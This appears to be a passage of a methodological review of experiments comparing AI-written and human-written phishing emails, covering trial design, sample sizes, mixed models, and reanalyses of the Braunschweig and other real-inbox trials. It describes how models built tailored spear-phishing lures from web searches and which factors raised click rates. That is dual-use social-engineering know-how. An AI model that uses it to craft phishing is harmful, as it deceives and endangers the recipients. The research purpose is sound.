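Bennett and colleagues also study a compromise that starts with two equal arms and compares the controls with past data partway through. If the two agree, fewer of the remaining participants go into the control arm. A phishing campaign could do this, but staff warn each other, so people who get their lure later may click less. If they do, and most of the later emails carry the AI lure, it will look less effective than it is unless the analysts compare the arms within each stage.

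Researchers who borrow an earlier rate should choose the method before seeing the results and report the answer for several weights on the earlier data, including zero. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration is similar for drug trials. According to Becaris Publishing, it recommends checking whether the prior conflicts with the trial data and repeating the analysis with other plausible priors and degrees of borrowing. At Braunschweig, these checks would have shown that the evidence for an effect of AI came from 2024, before the AI lure existed.

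## Choosing the writers, models and lures, and how many of each

A concurrent control determines when the human-written lures are sent and who receives them. Researchers still have to decide who writes the lures, what tools the writers have, and how many lures are needed to represent human or AI writing.

To test whether a model helps people write better lures, researchers have to randomly assign writers to work with or without it, because otherwise the better writers may all have used the model. They also have to randomly assign recipients to the finished lures, or one arm's lures may go to more careful staff. In a test of spear phishing, they have to assign targets to writers before the writing starts.

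### Two experiments on people doing the work

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran an uplift trial outside phishing. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models, over 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being assigned to a group, so the course could not explain a difference between the groups. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

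In the model arm, 5.2% of participants completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the control arm. The ratio is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with the model greatly reducing or greatly increasing the completion rate. Participants with a model did get further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

An experiment called SpearSim comes closer to phishing. Xu (2023), in *Modeling memory processes in phishing decision making using instance based learning*, describes 28 groups of four students working online. One student in each group adapted lures from templates, and the other three played office workers sorting their email. These three had invented identities and inboxes full of real messages from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and they believed the study was about managing email. Half the writers, chosen at random,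 got only basic facts about their targets, such as name, location and education. The other half also got details of their targets' family, employer and colleagues. Each writer produced nine lures, 252 in all.

The extra information multiplied the odds that a recipient would respond by 2.97 (95% interval about 1.2 to 7.2). *Personalized persuasion* (Xu, Singh and Rajivan, 2023) describes these recipients as 2.97 times more vulnerable, but the figure is an odds ratio. If 30% of recipients in the low-information groups had responded, the same odds ratio would put the response rate in the other groups at 56%, or 1.9 times the rate.

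SpearSim tested the effect of giving writers extra facts, not AI, and it recorded choices in a role-play instead of clicks. A researcher could turn it into an uplift trial by giving half the writers a model instead of extra facts. The same analysis would work, because Xu accounted for differences in skill between writers and did not treat the 252 lures as independent results.

### What makes a human arm fair

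The right skill level for the writers depends on what the trial tests. Experts suit a trial of whether AI can replace experts, and beginners suit a trial of whether it helps beginners. In either case, each writer can produce one lure without AI before being randomly assigned to an arm. The researchers can use those lures to balance skill across the arms and, later, to check whether the model helped weaker writers more.

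The time allowed also affects how well people write. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 99 students had about 15 minutes to write up to four text messages. SpearSim's writers took 6.8 minutes per lure, and Heiding's experts took 30. An uplift trial should give both arms the same time and record how much of it they use, since writers with a model may stop early.

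The information each writer gets needs even more care, because SpearSim suggests that extra facts about the target can triple the odds of success without any AI. If the model has more facts than the human writers, the effect of those facts will look like an effect of AI. Czybik and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their human writer the same information and the same invented senders as the model. That is fair for comparing texts, but if the researchers also want to know whether a model helps people find facts, both arms should do their own research.

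Rewards affect how hard people try. SpearSim's writers earned points for every success, while the students in the text-message pilot got course credit just for taking part. Rewarding success gives writers in both arms a reason to improve a mediocre draft.

Screening can make a human arm look better than it was. Francia and colleagues rejected 117 of the 363 student messages, mostly because they were incomplete or unusable. This is reasonable for measuring how good usable human messages are. In an uplift trial, however, it would hide one possible benefit of the model, that fewer writers fail to produce a usable message. Such a trial should include failed lures and count them as getting no clicks.

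Shortened links may also have put the human-written messages in the same study at a disadvantage. Most of the students (71%) typed a placeholder instead of a link, and the researchers replaced it with a shortened link. Only one AI message had a placeholder. Ten of the 25 people who judged the messages said that shortened links worried them, so part of any gap may come from the links rather than the writing. Francia and colleagues recommend using the same kind of link in every message.

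The number of writers matters because even a thousand emails from one person give a precise estimate of only that person's click rate, which is little evidence about other people's. An experiment can include many writers if it does not need a real workplace. In *Creative Persuasion* (Rajivan and Gonzalez, 2018), 105 people wrote phishing emails for rewards and 340 others sorted them from harmless ones.

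### What to fix about the AI arm, and how fast it ages

An "AI-written" lure can be a model's first output, the best of fifty attempts, or a model's draft that a person rewrote. All three are worth testing, but they are different treatments.

Picking the best output can create an advantage that has nothing to do with AI. Suppose the click rates of a model's lures have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If researchers could always identify the best of three lures, they would raise the click rate by about 4.2 points on average. People cannot judge lures that well, so the real gain is smaller, but nobody knows by how much. For their generic AI lure, Czybik and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write three candidates and chose the one that best fitted their design. Francia and colleagues avoided the problem by generating three messages per prompt and using two of them at random. A trial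 can also address it by having the same panel choose one of three human lures and one of three AI lures, without knowing which are which.

If people edit the model's lures, the AI arm tests the person and the model together. Researchers who edit should log their changes and the time they spend, or the editor's skill will count as the model's.

Other researchers also need to know which model version a study used. Francia and colleagues accessed GPT-4 through a general name that can point to different versions over time, and they did not record which version answered, so nobody can now repeat the GPT-4 step exactly. They advise others to record the provider, the exact version and date, the prompts and settings, the number of outputs, any retries or blocked requests, and how they selected the outputs.

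New models come out faster than trials can be run and published. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the text-message study appeared in a journal in August 2026. *Engineered Persuasion*, also from 2026, tested GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Hong and colleagues let participants use new models as they came out. Two came out during the eight-week study, one of them four days before it ended, so their result reflects a mixture of models, mostly the older ones. They warn against reading it as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, partly because people are also getting better at using them.

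A failure to find uplift with an old model is weak evidence about a new one. A large uplift is more likely to hold for newer models, since they are unlikely to be worse at the task, though their safeguards may be stricter. Researchers can test new models sooner if they keep the lures from the unaided writers. They then need new lures only for the AI arm, and can send both sets to fresh recipients at the same time. This controls for changes in recipients over time, but the people who write the new AI lures might differ from those who wrote the old human ones.

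### Why one lure per arm is not enough

If a human writes a lure about a password, a model writes one about annual leave, and the model's lure gets more clicks, either the model or the topic could be responsible. Sending both emails to a million people would not show which.

In SpearSim, lures based on a job-application story had 8.24 times the odds of success of those about a bank account, a bigger effect than that of giving writers extra information. This did not bias the comparison between high-information and low-information writers, because every writer produced three lures for each of three stories. If the low-information writers had used only the bank story and the high-information writers only the job story, the comparison would have shown an odds ratio of about 24, the product of the two effects.

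In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark raised the same problem about experiments that use words. Researchers tested whether their results would hold for other people, but not for other words. Wolsiefer explains that such a result applies to new participants only if they see exactly the same material. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives an example in which some therapists use a new treatment and others the standard one. If the analysis accounts only for differences among patients, the skill of a few good therapists may be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. An uplift trial closely resembles this example, with writers in place of therapists and recipients in place of patients.

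The remedy is to use many lures per arm. If lures' click rates have a standard deviation of σ and each arm has *k* lures, the gap in click rate between two equally good arms has a standard deviation of σ√(2/*k*). When σ is 5 points, that is about 7 points with one lure per arm and 2.2 points with ten. The ten lures in Ho and colleagues' hospital study had a standard deviation of about 10 points, which would double both figures.

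More recipients cannot replace more lures. The table assumes an average click rate of 10% in both arms and σ = 5 points.

| Lures per arm | Spread of the gap, 1,000 recipients per arm | Spread of the gap, 10,000 recipients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 10 | 2.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 50 | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |

An ordinary significance test ignores the variation between lures. With one lure and 1,000 recipients per arm, it would find a significant difference between equally good kinds of writing in about 71% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. With 10,000 recipients per arm, the figure rises to about 91%, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect that these two particular emails differ. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, also found by simulation that the false positive rate can be at least ten times the intended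 rate in extreme cases.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, recommend mixed models, which estimate the variation between people and between materials together. For phishing, such a model could be

log odds of a click = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the writer had a model, otherwise 0) + topic + writer + lure

The writer and lure terms represent random draws from all the writers and lures the trial might have used. The odds ratio for having a model is e^β₁, and its interval widens if writers or lures vary a lot. The method fails with one lure per arm, because the lure term is then confounded with β₁.

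Researchers can also give both arms the same topics. Suppose the 5-point spread combines a 4-point spread from the topic and a 3-point spread from the writing (4² + 3² = 5²). Matching the topics removes the topic's part, and with ten lures per arm the spread of the gap falls from 2.2 points to 1.3. But a model may help partly by suggesting better topics, and a trial that assigns the topics does not measure that help.

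### How many recipients and writers

The sample-size formula from the Braunschweig example also works here. Its factor of 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where the 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5% and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 4% against 6%, the number of people per arm is:

- *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) = 0.0384 + 0.0564 = 0.0948
- (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² = 0.02² = 0.0004
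- *n* = 7.85 × 0.0948 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,860

Detecting a difference between click rates of 4% and 5% takes about 6,740 people per arm, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. The invented trial, with 1,000 people per arm, had only about a 54% chance of detecting its 2-point difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims. At that threshold, detecting a difference between 4% and 6% would take about 3,150 people per arm.

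These numbers can be badly wrong if the expected rates are wrong. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. The tasks were much harder than expected, and at the success rate they observed in the control arm, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A pilot with a few hundred recipients would give a phishing team a rough estimate of the click rate on its human-written emails.

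The formula also assumes that only recipients vary. Suppose each writer produces several lures, and the writers' average click rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points within each arm. The table gives the number of recipients needed to detect a difference between click rates of 4% and 6%.

| Writers per arm | Recipients per arm | Recipients per writer |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | No number is enough | |
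| 20 | 8,650 | 432 |
| 40 | 3,060 | 77 |
| 60 | 2,520 | 42 |
| 100 | 2,210 | 22 |

With 15 writers per arm, chance differences between the writers who got the model and those who didn't are already too large, and adding recipients does not reduce them. Going from 20 writers to 40 cuts the number of recipients needed by over 5,000 per arm, which is probably cheaper and certainly deceives fewer people.

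A trial needs fewer writers if each one works both with and without the model, because differences in skill between writers then cancel out. But writers may carry ideas from the model into their unaided lures. Having everyone write unaided first prevents that, but then practice could explain any improvement in the later lures. Separate groups are safer if enough writers are available.

### Showing that AI and human lures do equally well

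A trial that finds no significant difference between two kinds of lure may have been too small to detect one, so it doesn't show that they are equal. In the text-message study, participants said they would click on 28% of the AI messages and 21% of the human ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points in favour of the humans to 16.3 points in favour of the AI. Francia and colleagues rightly conclude that they showed neither that the AI was better nor that the two were equivalent.

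To support a claim of equality, researchers have to state a margin in advance, meaning the largest difference that they would still consider unimportant. They can claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. If both true rates are 4%, an 80% chance of success requires about

*n* = 10.5 × 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ (margin)²

people per arm, or 2,020 for a margin of 2 points and 8,070 for 1 point. Variation between lures and writers raises both numbers.

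The margin has to suit the human click rate. A margin of 2 points is strict when the human rate is 30%, but at 4% it would count an AI lure as equal even if it drew almost 50% more clicks. Some questions need a margin on one side only. An attacker who gets AI lures almost free doesn't need them to match human ones, so it may be enough to show that they are at most 1 point worse. Showing this takes about 6,030 people per arm.

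### One complete design

Suppose the question is whether access to a model raises the click rate of generic lures written by people with no experience of phishing. A large employer, with the consent of an elected staff council, could host the following trial:

1. The researchers recruit 80 writers from outside the company and pay them by the hour, with a bonus for clicks. Each writes one unaided lure. A panel scores these, and the researchers pair writers with similar scores and randomly give one of each pair the model.
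2. All the writers take the same short course and get the same facts about the company. They work in supervised rooms. The control arm has a search engine without AI summaries, and the model arm has one fixed version of a model.
3. Each writer produces one lure on each of four assigned topics, 320 in all, with equal time. The organisers add the same kind of sender and link to each. Reviewers who don't know the arm remove only lures that could cause harm, and a removed or unfinished lure counts as getting no clicks.
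4. A computer randomly assigns 6,400 employees to the lures, 20 to each. Nobody gets more than one, and the sending times are random within the same three days.
5. The main outcome is clicks per email sent, counted for seven days after each email. The researchers publish the mixed model and a 2-point equivalence margin before sending anything.

If the writers vary as in the table above, this trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 6%. If the model makes no difference, it has about a 70% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points. The trial doesn't need to measure any single lure well, and 20 recipients per lure are too few to do so.

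To test whether the model can work without a writer, the researchers could add a third arm of 160 lures, drawn at random from those the model produces alone, and send them to another 3,200 people. They could then use the logged working time to compare the arms by clicks per hour of labour.

If the click rates in the two main arms were 4% and 6%, about 320 people would click, and the staff council should know that number before it agrees to the trial. Employers with fewer staff could run the trial jointly, using the same protocol and randomising recipients within each company. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends repeating this type of experiment with new materials as well as new participants, so a second employer should send new lures.

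## Judging the trials run in real inboxes

Several trials have sent AI-written and human-written phishing emails to thousands of unwitting recipients, and their results seem to conflict. One reports that AI nearly triples the click rate, and another that it matches a professional writer. In a third, the AI-written emails drew far more clicks than the human-written ones at two companies and far fewer at another. Most of the conflict arises because the trials compared the AI-written emails with different things.

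### Who could receive which email at Braunschweig

For the Braunschweig trial, Czybik and colleagues searched the web for each of the 7,741 staff addresses and found public information about 4,010 of their owners. The other 3,731 people could only get a generic lure, because the researchers had nothing to tailor an email to. Half of them, chosen at random, got the AI-written version and the rest got the human-written one.

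The people with public information could get any of the four kinds of email. The researchers first drew 100 of them at random for human-written spear phishing. They sorted the rest into three groups of about 1,300 by the length of the profile a model had written of each person. They then drew 100 people from each group for each of the two generic lures, and the remaining 3,310 people got AI-written spear phishing.

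The trial therefore contains two experiments. One compares all four kinds of email among people with public information, and the other compares only the two generic lures among everyone else. The table gives clicks out of emails delivered.

| Lure | People with public information | People without | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spear, AI-written | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) |
| Spear, human-written | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | | 24 of 99 (24.2%) |
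| Generic, AI-written | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) | 65 of 1,735 (3.7%) |
| Generic, human-written | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) | 79 of 1,918 (4.1%) |

The AI-written spear phishing came from small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which ran on a single graphics card. The models summarised what the search found, chose one of 12 invented senders and wrote the email. Most of the emails were about university matters such as conferences, seminars and joint research. Before the trial, ten volunteers rated samples from several models without knowing which model wrote each one, and the researchers used the ratings to choose the model that would write the emails. The generic AI lure came from GPT-4o, a larger commercial model, so the two AI arms differ in model as well as tailoring.

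The whole process took about 45 seconds of computing per email. The 100 human-written spear-phishing emails took a senior researcher 11 hours and 40 minutes in all.

One strength of this design is that almost every recipient of spear phishing got a different email. The 10.4% click rate is an average over more than 3,000 AI-written lures, so one unusually successful email could not have produced it. The generic arms lack this strength because they used only one lure each.

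### How a ratio of 2.74 becomes 1.8

According to Czybik and colleagues, personalised emails drew 2.74 times as many clicks as generic ones. The final text, which Czybik and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026, keeps that ratio and says that phishing personalised by language models "almost triples" the click rate. The published counts show where the 2.74 comes from and what happens to it when the two groups become more alike:

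- all personalised emails against all generic ones: (354 ÷ 3,276) ÷ (144 ÷ 3,653) = 2.74
- AI-written personalised emails against all generic ones: (330 ÷ 3,177) ÷ (144 ÷ 3,653) = 2.64
- the same, but only among people with public information: (330 ÷ 3,177) ÷ (32 ÷ 547) = 1.78

The first ratio includes the human-written spear phishing among the personalised emails. That is a fair way to measure personalisation in general, but it attributes to AI 24 clicks on emails that a person wrote. Removing those emails makes little difference because there were only 99 of them.

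The last step makes a large difference. About 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people with no public information, none of whom could have received spear phishing. They clicked on 3.6% of the generic lures, while people with public information clicked on 5.9%. Perhaps some of them rarely use their university address, which would also explain why it appears nowhere on the web. The ratio of 2.64 mixes the effect of tailoring with this difference between the two groups of staff. Among people who could have received either type of email, AI-written spear phishing drew 1.78 times as many clicks as the generic lures, with a 95% interval from 1.25 to 2.5. The difference is 4.5 percentage points, with an interval from 2.3 to 6.8.

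AI tailoring therefore probably raised the click rate, but by less than the headline figure. When discussing costs, Czybik and colleagues apply the 2.74 specifically to users with public information, but their own counts for that group give 1.78.

The ratio also depends on which generic lure is the control. It is 2.1 against the human-written lure (interval 1.25 to 3.5) and 1.5 against the AI-written one (0.96 to 2.4). The second interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't rule out that a good generic email from GPT-4o does as well as thousands of tailored ones from smaller models. None of these intervals accounts for how much generic lures differ from each other. If they differed as much as the ten lures that Ho and colleagues studied at a hospital system, the interval around 1.78 would run from roughly 0.4 to 8. The trial is good evidence that tailoring beat these two generic emails, but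 much weaker evidence that it would beat most others.

*AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, opens by calling AI-written phishing three times as effective as generic phishing but later gives yet another ratio, 2.4. The lower figure matches 10.0% divided by the 4.1% for the human-written generic lure, with the two kinds of staff again combined.

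### Emails that did not arrive

The 10.0% click rate for AI-written spear phishing divides by emails sent instead of emails delivered. One table lists 3,310 of these emails as delivered, but that is the number sent. Czybik and colleagues make the same mistake with the generic lures sent to people with public information. They report click rates of 6.0% and 4.7%, but the rates per delivered email are 6.8% and 4.9%.

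These slips change the results very little. The differences in delivery are harder to dismiss. The trial randomly assigned emails to the people with public information, so dead addresses should be about equally common in each arm. But 4% of the AI-written spear phishing emails failed to arrive, compared with 6% of the human-written generic emails and 12% of the AI-written generic ones. The gap between 4% and 12% is far too large to be due to chance. Among people without public information, the AI-written generic email also failed to arrive more often than the human-written one (21% against 12%).

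Dead addresses alone can't explain this pattern. Something about the AI-written generic email, its sender or the way it was sent must have kept some copies from being delivered, despite the exemption from the spam filter. The people who did get it may therefore not be typical.

Dividing by emails sent avoids that problem. Among people with public information, it raises the ratio of AI-written spear phishing to generic phishing from 1.78 to 1.87 (interval 1.31 to 2.66). The main finding therefore holds with either denominator, and "a little under double" describes the difference better than "almost triple".

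### Would the effect be larger elsewhere?

Czybik and colleagues give several reasons why their click rates may be too low. Staff had been warned that an exercise was coming, the university trains them regularly, and the researchers used small local models instead of the best commercial ones. They also used only the first five results of each web search and left out sites that are harder to read automatically, such as LinkedIn. BIFOLD repeats the main reasons and concludes that the true effect is probably larger. But it overstates the warning when it says that participants knew in advance they were in a study. The briefing announced only a training exercise, and staff learned about the study afterwards.

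A warning and regular training should lower the click rate for generic lures as well as for spear phishing, so organizations without them should see more clicks but not a higher ratio of spear phishing clicks to generic ones. The training may even have made the ratio too high, because the human-written generic lure came from a template in the university's earlier training. Only 19 of the 498 people who clicked completed a questionnaire about the emails. On a scale from 1 to 6, those who had received the AI-written spear phishing rated its plausibility at 4.1 on average, and the two who had received the human-written generic lure gave it an average of 2.5.

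The use of small models is a better reason to expect a larger effect, because a stronger model would improve only the AI-written emails. ChatGPT wrote better profiles in the small test with consenting people, but that test did not measure clicks, and the trial's results show that a better profile doesn't guarantee a better email.

### Longer profiles did not help

At Braunschweig, the people with the longest profiles clicked on AI-written spear phishing half as often as the others, although one would expect AI to write more convincing emails to people it knows more about. For each group, the table compares the people who got AI-written spear phishing with those who got either of the generic lures.

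| Length of profile | Spear, AI-written | Generic, both lures | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 | 1.2 to 4.3 |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.2 |

For people with long profiles, tailoring made no clear difference. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles and drifted away from the concrete facts that make an email seem personal. As evidence, they report that a median of 17% of the words in a long profile reappeared in the email, compared with 18% for short and medium profiles.

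A difference of one percentage point is a weak explanation for half as many clicks, and 17% of a longer profile may even be more words. Another measure, which compares the most frequent words in the profile and the email, does show less overlap for long profiles, but the differences are again modest. 70% of the emails based on long profiles fell into the lowest band of overlap, compared with 65% for short ones and 62% for medium ones.

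The recipients may also have differed. People with long profiles are probably often senior academics, who get many unsolicited invitations to conferences and collaborations and delete most of them. This group clicked on the generic lures about as often as everyone else, which suggests they aren't more careful in general, but they could still be tired of conference invitations. To separate the effect of profile length from differences between recipients, the researchers could have given the model a shortened profile for a random half of this group.

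This matters for predicting what better models would do. A stronger model could gain a lot from the extra facts if the tested models used them poorly, but it would need a different approach if prominent people ignore this kind of invitation whoever writes it.

### AI against skilled writers

At Braunschweig, only the comparison between human-written and AI-written spear phishing changes the writer while keeping the tailoring constant. Both kinds of email went to randomly chosen people about whom public information was available, and the human writer had the same information and senders as the models. The human-written emails drew 2.3 times as many clicks as the AI-written ones (interval 1.6 to 3.4).

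That interval accounts only for chance variation among the recipients. One expert wrote all the human emails, so the trial provides strong evidence that this person beat these models but little evidence about how other people would have done. It provides no evidence about how the expert would have done with a model's help.

Nothing in the trial supports treating the 24.2% as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve, as Czybik and colleagues do. The human writer had only seven minutes per email and might have done better with an hour. A model could outperform a hurried person, and in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, which used volunteers and stronger models, AI already matched human experts.

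Bethany and colleagues also compared AI with a skilled writer, a communications professional at the university where they ran their trial. They describe this person as being at the upper end of human ability to write persuasively. That may be true for ordinary messages, but a communications professional is not necessarily an expert in phishing. The professional and GPT-4 got the same written instructions, and each wrote one email on each of three topics. The researchers then edited the human-written emails to match the AI-written ones in sender, subject matter, personal detail and urgency.

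The comparison included all 9,129 employees in the trial, of whom 4,652 received a human-written email and 4,477 an AI-written one. The paper describes the employees only as "sampled in random order", but the six groups had between 1,479 and 1,591 people each, which fits random assignment. The table gives clicks per email sent.

| Topic | Human-written | AI-written | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
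| Request from a supervisor | 334 of 1,541 (21.7%) | 318 of 1,490 (21.3%) | 0.98 | 0.86 to 1.13 |
| Upcoming event | 106 of 1,591 (6.7%) | 153 of 1,479 (10.3%) | 1.55 | 1.22 to 1.97 |
| Job offer | 68 of 1,520 (4.5%) | 73 of 1,508 (4.8%) | 1.08 | 0.78 to 1.49 |
| All three | 508 of 4,652 (10.9%) | 544 of 4,477 (12.2%) | 1.11 | 0.99 to 1.25 |

The paper's text and tables disagree in two places. The text describes the overall results as relatively similar, but one table marks the overall difference in clicks as statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for multiple tests. The reported test statistic, 1.84, corresponds to a probability of about 6.6% before any correction, and a correction can only raise it. The mark is therefore an error, and the text correctly does not claim a difference. The text also wrongly lists the architecture college as having the highest click rate,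 at 13.3%, when the table gives 16.9% for the business college and 14.5% for the honours college. This error does not affect the comparison between AI and human writing.

Bethany and colleagues conclude that the AI-written emails were as effective as the professional's. The overall difference is 1.2 percentage points in favour of AI, with an interval from −0.1 to 2.5. This is good evidence that AI did at least about as well on these three pairs of emails. It doesn't show that AI and the professional were equally effective, and the researchers did not decide in advance how small a difference would count as equal.

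Nearly all of the AI's overall lead comes from the pair of emails about the event. A different professional might have written a better email about that event, or GPT-4 a worse one. A simple way to allow for this is to treat each of the three ratios as one observation. The average is then 1.18, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 2.15. Even with more than 9,000 participants, three pairs are too few to establish whether AI would beat this writer on a fourth topic.

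The editing is another limitation. It removed differences unrelated to wording, which is useful for comparing texts, but it changed only the human-written emails and made them more like the AI-written ones. If the professional had found a better angle than GPT-4, the editing may have removed it.

The sender's address may also have masked the effect of the writing. These emails imitated messages from inside the university, as if an attacker had taken over a colleague's account. The researchers sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 completed it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their agreement that the internal address had influenced their trust at 4.8 on average, compared with 3.4 for urgency. If people click because they trust the address, a good writer and a mediocre one may get similar results. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*,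 a master's thesis at Utrecht University on another phishing simulation in real inboxes, recommends that future studies look at the sender's identity. A trial could do this by sending each text from both an internal and an outside address.

### What security companies reported

Companies that sell security services published some of the earliest comparisons. In 2023, IBM tested one human-written and one AI-written email on employees of a healthcare company. The human-written email drew clicks from 14% of recipients and the AI-written one from 11%. According to the news site TechRepublic, recipients also reported the AI-written email as suspicious more often.

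The test involved about 800 employees, and even if each email had gone to 800 people, the confidence interval for the difference of 3 percentage points would include zero. IBM's researchers credited their success partly to emotional intelligence and partly to their choice of topic, since they wrote about a real programme at the company while the AI picked a broad subject. Choosing the topic is part of the job, so this difference is fair in a test of who does the whole job better, but it spoils a comparison of who writes better.

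Hoxhunt, a Finnish company that sells phishing training, has repeated its comparison of AI and human lures as models improved. In 2023 it reported click rates of 2.9% for ChatGPT's lures and 4.2% for those by its own specialists, a ratio of 0.69. It reported that AI was 10% less effective than its specialists in November 2024 and 24% more effective in March 2025, giving ratios of 0.90 and 1.24.

Better models could plausibly explain this apparently steady progress, but so could other changes between the tests. The later tests used an AI agent that Hoxhunt had developed, so the results reflect the company's engineering as well as the underlying models. The human-written lures also changed. If the specialists' later lures were weaker, or staff had learned to recognise their style, the ratio would have risen without any improvement in AI. Keeping one human-written lure unchanged in every test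 would have helped to separate these explanations.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the results, though it isn't obvious which result suits them. Alarming findings about AI help them sell training, but a win for a company's own specialists is also good advertising. The tests are useful as a historical record that human-written lures still did better in early 2023, but they are weak evidence about the size of the difference, then or now.

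### When the topic changes along with the writer

Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, report the largest of these trials, with 71,309 emails sent to staff at three companies in Central Europe. Most of the emails tested whether people would follow a QR code as readily as a button, rather than anything about AI. The researchers wrote one email with a button and an otherwise identical one with a QR code, and used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) for a third.

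The human-written emails asked staff to set up an extra login step to unblock their account. The AI-written email invited them to a survey on a subject that mattered to the company. The model had picked that subject from the company's public posts. The researchers assembled the final email and added logos and images.

Weinz and colleagues report page visits as a share of emails read. Their counts also give the click rate per email sent, whose denominator doesn't depend on how many people opened the email because of its subject line.

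| Company | Button email, human-written | Survey email, AI-written | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitality, 50 to 250 employees | 2 of 21 (9.5%) | 8 of 18 (44.4%) | 4.7 |
| Finance, about 1,500 employees | 12 of 567 (2.1%) | 125 of 589 (21.2%) | 10.0 |
| Manufacturing, over 30,000 employees | 936 of 17,751 (5.3%) | 499 of 17,753 (2.8%) | 0.53 |
| All three | 950 of 18,339 (5.2%) | 632 of 18,360 (3.4%) | 0.66 |

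The AI-written email seems to have increased clicks tenfold at the finance company and halved them at the manufacturer. Both results come from hundreds or thousands of people randomly assigned to one email or the other, so neither is likely to be due to chance. The combined ratio of 0.66 is almost meaningless because 97% of these emails went to the manufacturer.

Weinz and colleagues suggest that the human-written email did badly at the finance company because staff already used the extra login step and didn't need to set it up. If so, the ratio of 10 mostly reflects a bad choice of topic for the human-written email. They also suggest that a survey may have interested few people in the manufacturer's large and varied workforce, while a blocked account worries anyone. They decline to test the difference between the AI-written and human-written emails statistically because there are "too many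 differences between these emails".

They are right, and the trial has no matched human arm. Its control is concurrent and randomized, which controls for differences between recipients, but nobody wrote a survey invitation without AI. The researchers could have created a matched arm by giving a human writer the same public posts and task. Czybik and colleagues nevertheless list this trial among those that compare AI-written emails with a human baseline.

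Their own generic arms have the same weakness. At Braunschweig, too, the human-written generic lure was about a login and the AI-written one was an invitation to a survey. The ratio of survey clicks to login clicks was 0.91 there, 0.53 at the manufacturer and 10 at the finance company. In all three places a model wrote the survey email and people wrote the login email, so the nineteenfold range must come mostly from how well each topic suited the workplace, along with differences in the models and the individual emails. A trial run only at the finance company would have appeared to show a large advantage for AI.

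The two human-written emails were better matched, differing only in that one had a button and the other a QR code. Of the people who read them, 8.0% followed the button and 7.8% the code. The interval for the difference, −0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, lies within the 1-point margin that Weinz and colleagues had set for treating the two as equal. However, the manufacturer had sent 98% of the QR emails in January 2024, months before the researchers sent the button emails. The result therefore relies largely on a historical control, though one with nearly the same wording and the same employer.

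A master's thesis by Nathan Sniegowski at Marquette University, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Generated Phishing Campaigns* (2025), covers 23,743 recipients and also compares generic AI-written emails with human-written ones. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary, its main finding is that AI-written emails often seemed more credible because they fit the context and read more smoothly. Emails that seem more credible don't necessarily draw more clicks, and the summary gives no click rates, number of lures or description of the writers. The sample size alone doesn't justify giving the thesis much weight, since the trial at the three companies was even larger and still can't isolate the effect of AI.

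### The trials side by side

In the table, a ratio above 1 means the AI-written lures drew more clicks than the control. The human writer and the model had the same task only in Bethany and colleagues' trial and in the spear-phishing comparison at Braunschweig. None of the trials randomly assigned writers to work with or without a model, so none directly measures the uplift a person gets from access to one. The models are also old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023 or earlier, and the models at Braunschweig were already small when the researchers chose them.

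| Trial | Control | Lures per arm | Human writers | Model | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czybik and colleagues, spear against human spear | Concurrent and random, same information | About 3,300 AI, 100 human | One senior researcher | Open models, 3 to 14 billion parameters | Ratio 0.43 (0.30 to 0.62) |
| Czybik and colleagues, spear against generic, people with public information | Concurrent and random, but not tailored | About 3,300 AI spear, 2 generic | Adapted training template for one of the generic lures | The same open models; GPT-4o for the other generic lure | Ratio 1.78 (1.25 to 2.5) |
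| Czybik and colleagues, generic against generic | Concurrent and random, different topic | 1 AI, 1 human | Adapted training template | GPT-4o | Ratio 0.91 (0.66 to 1.25) |
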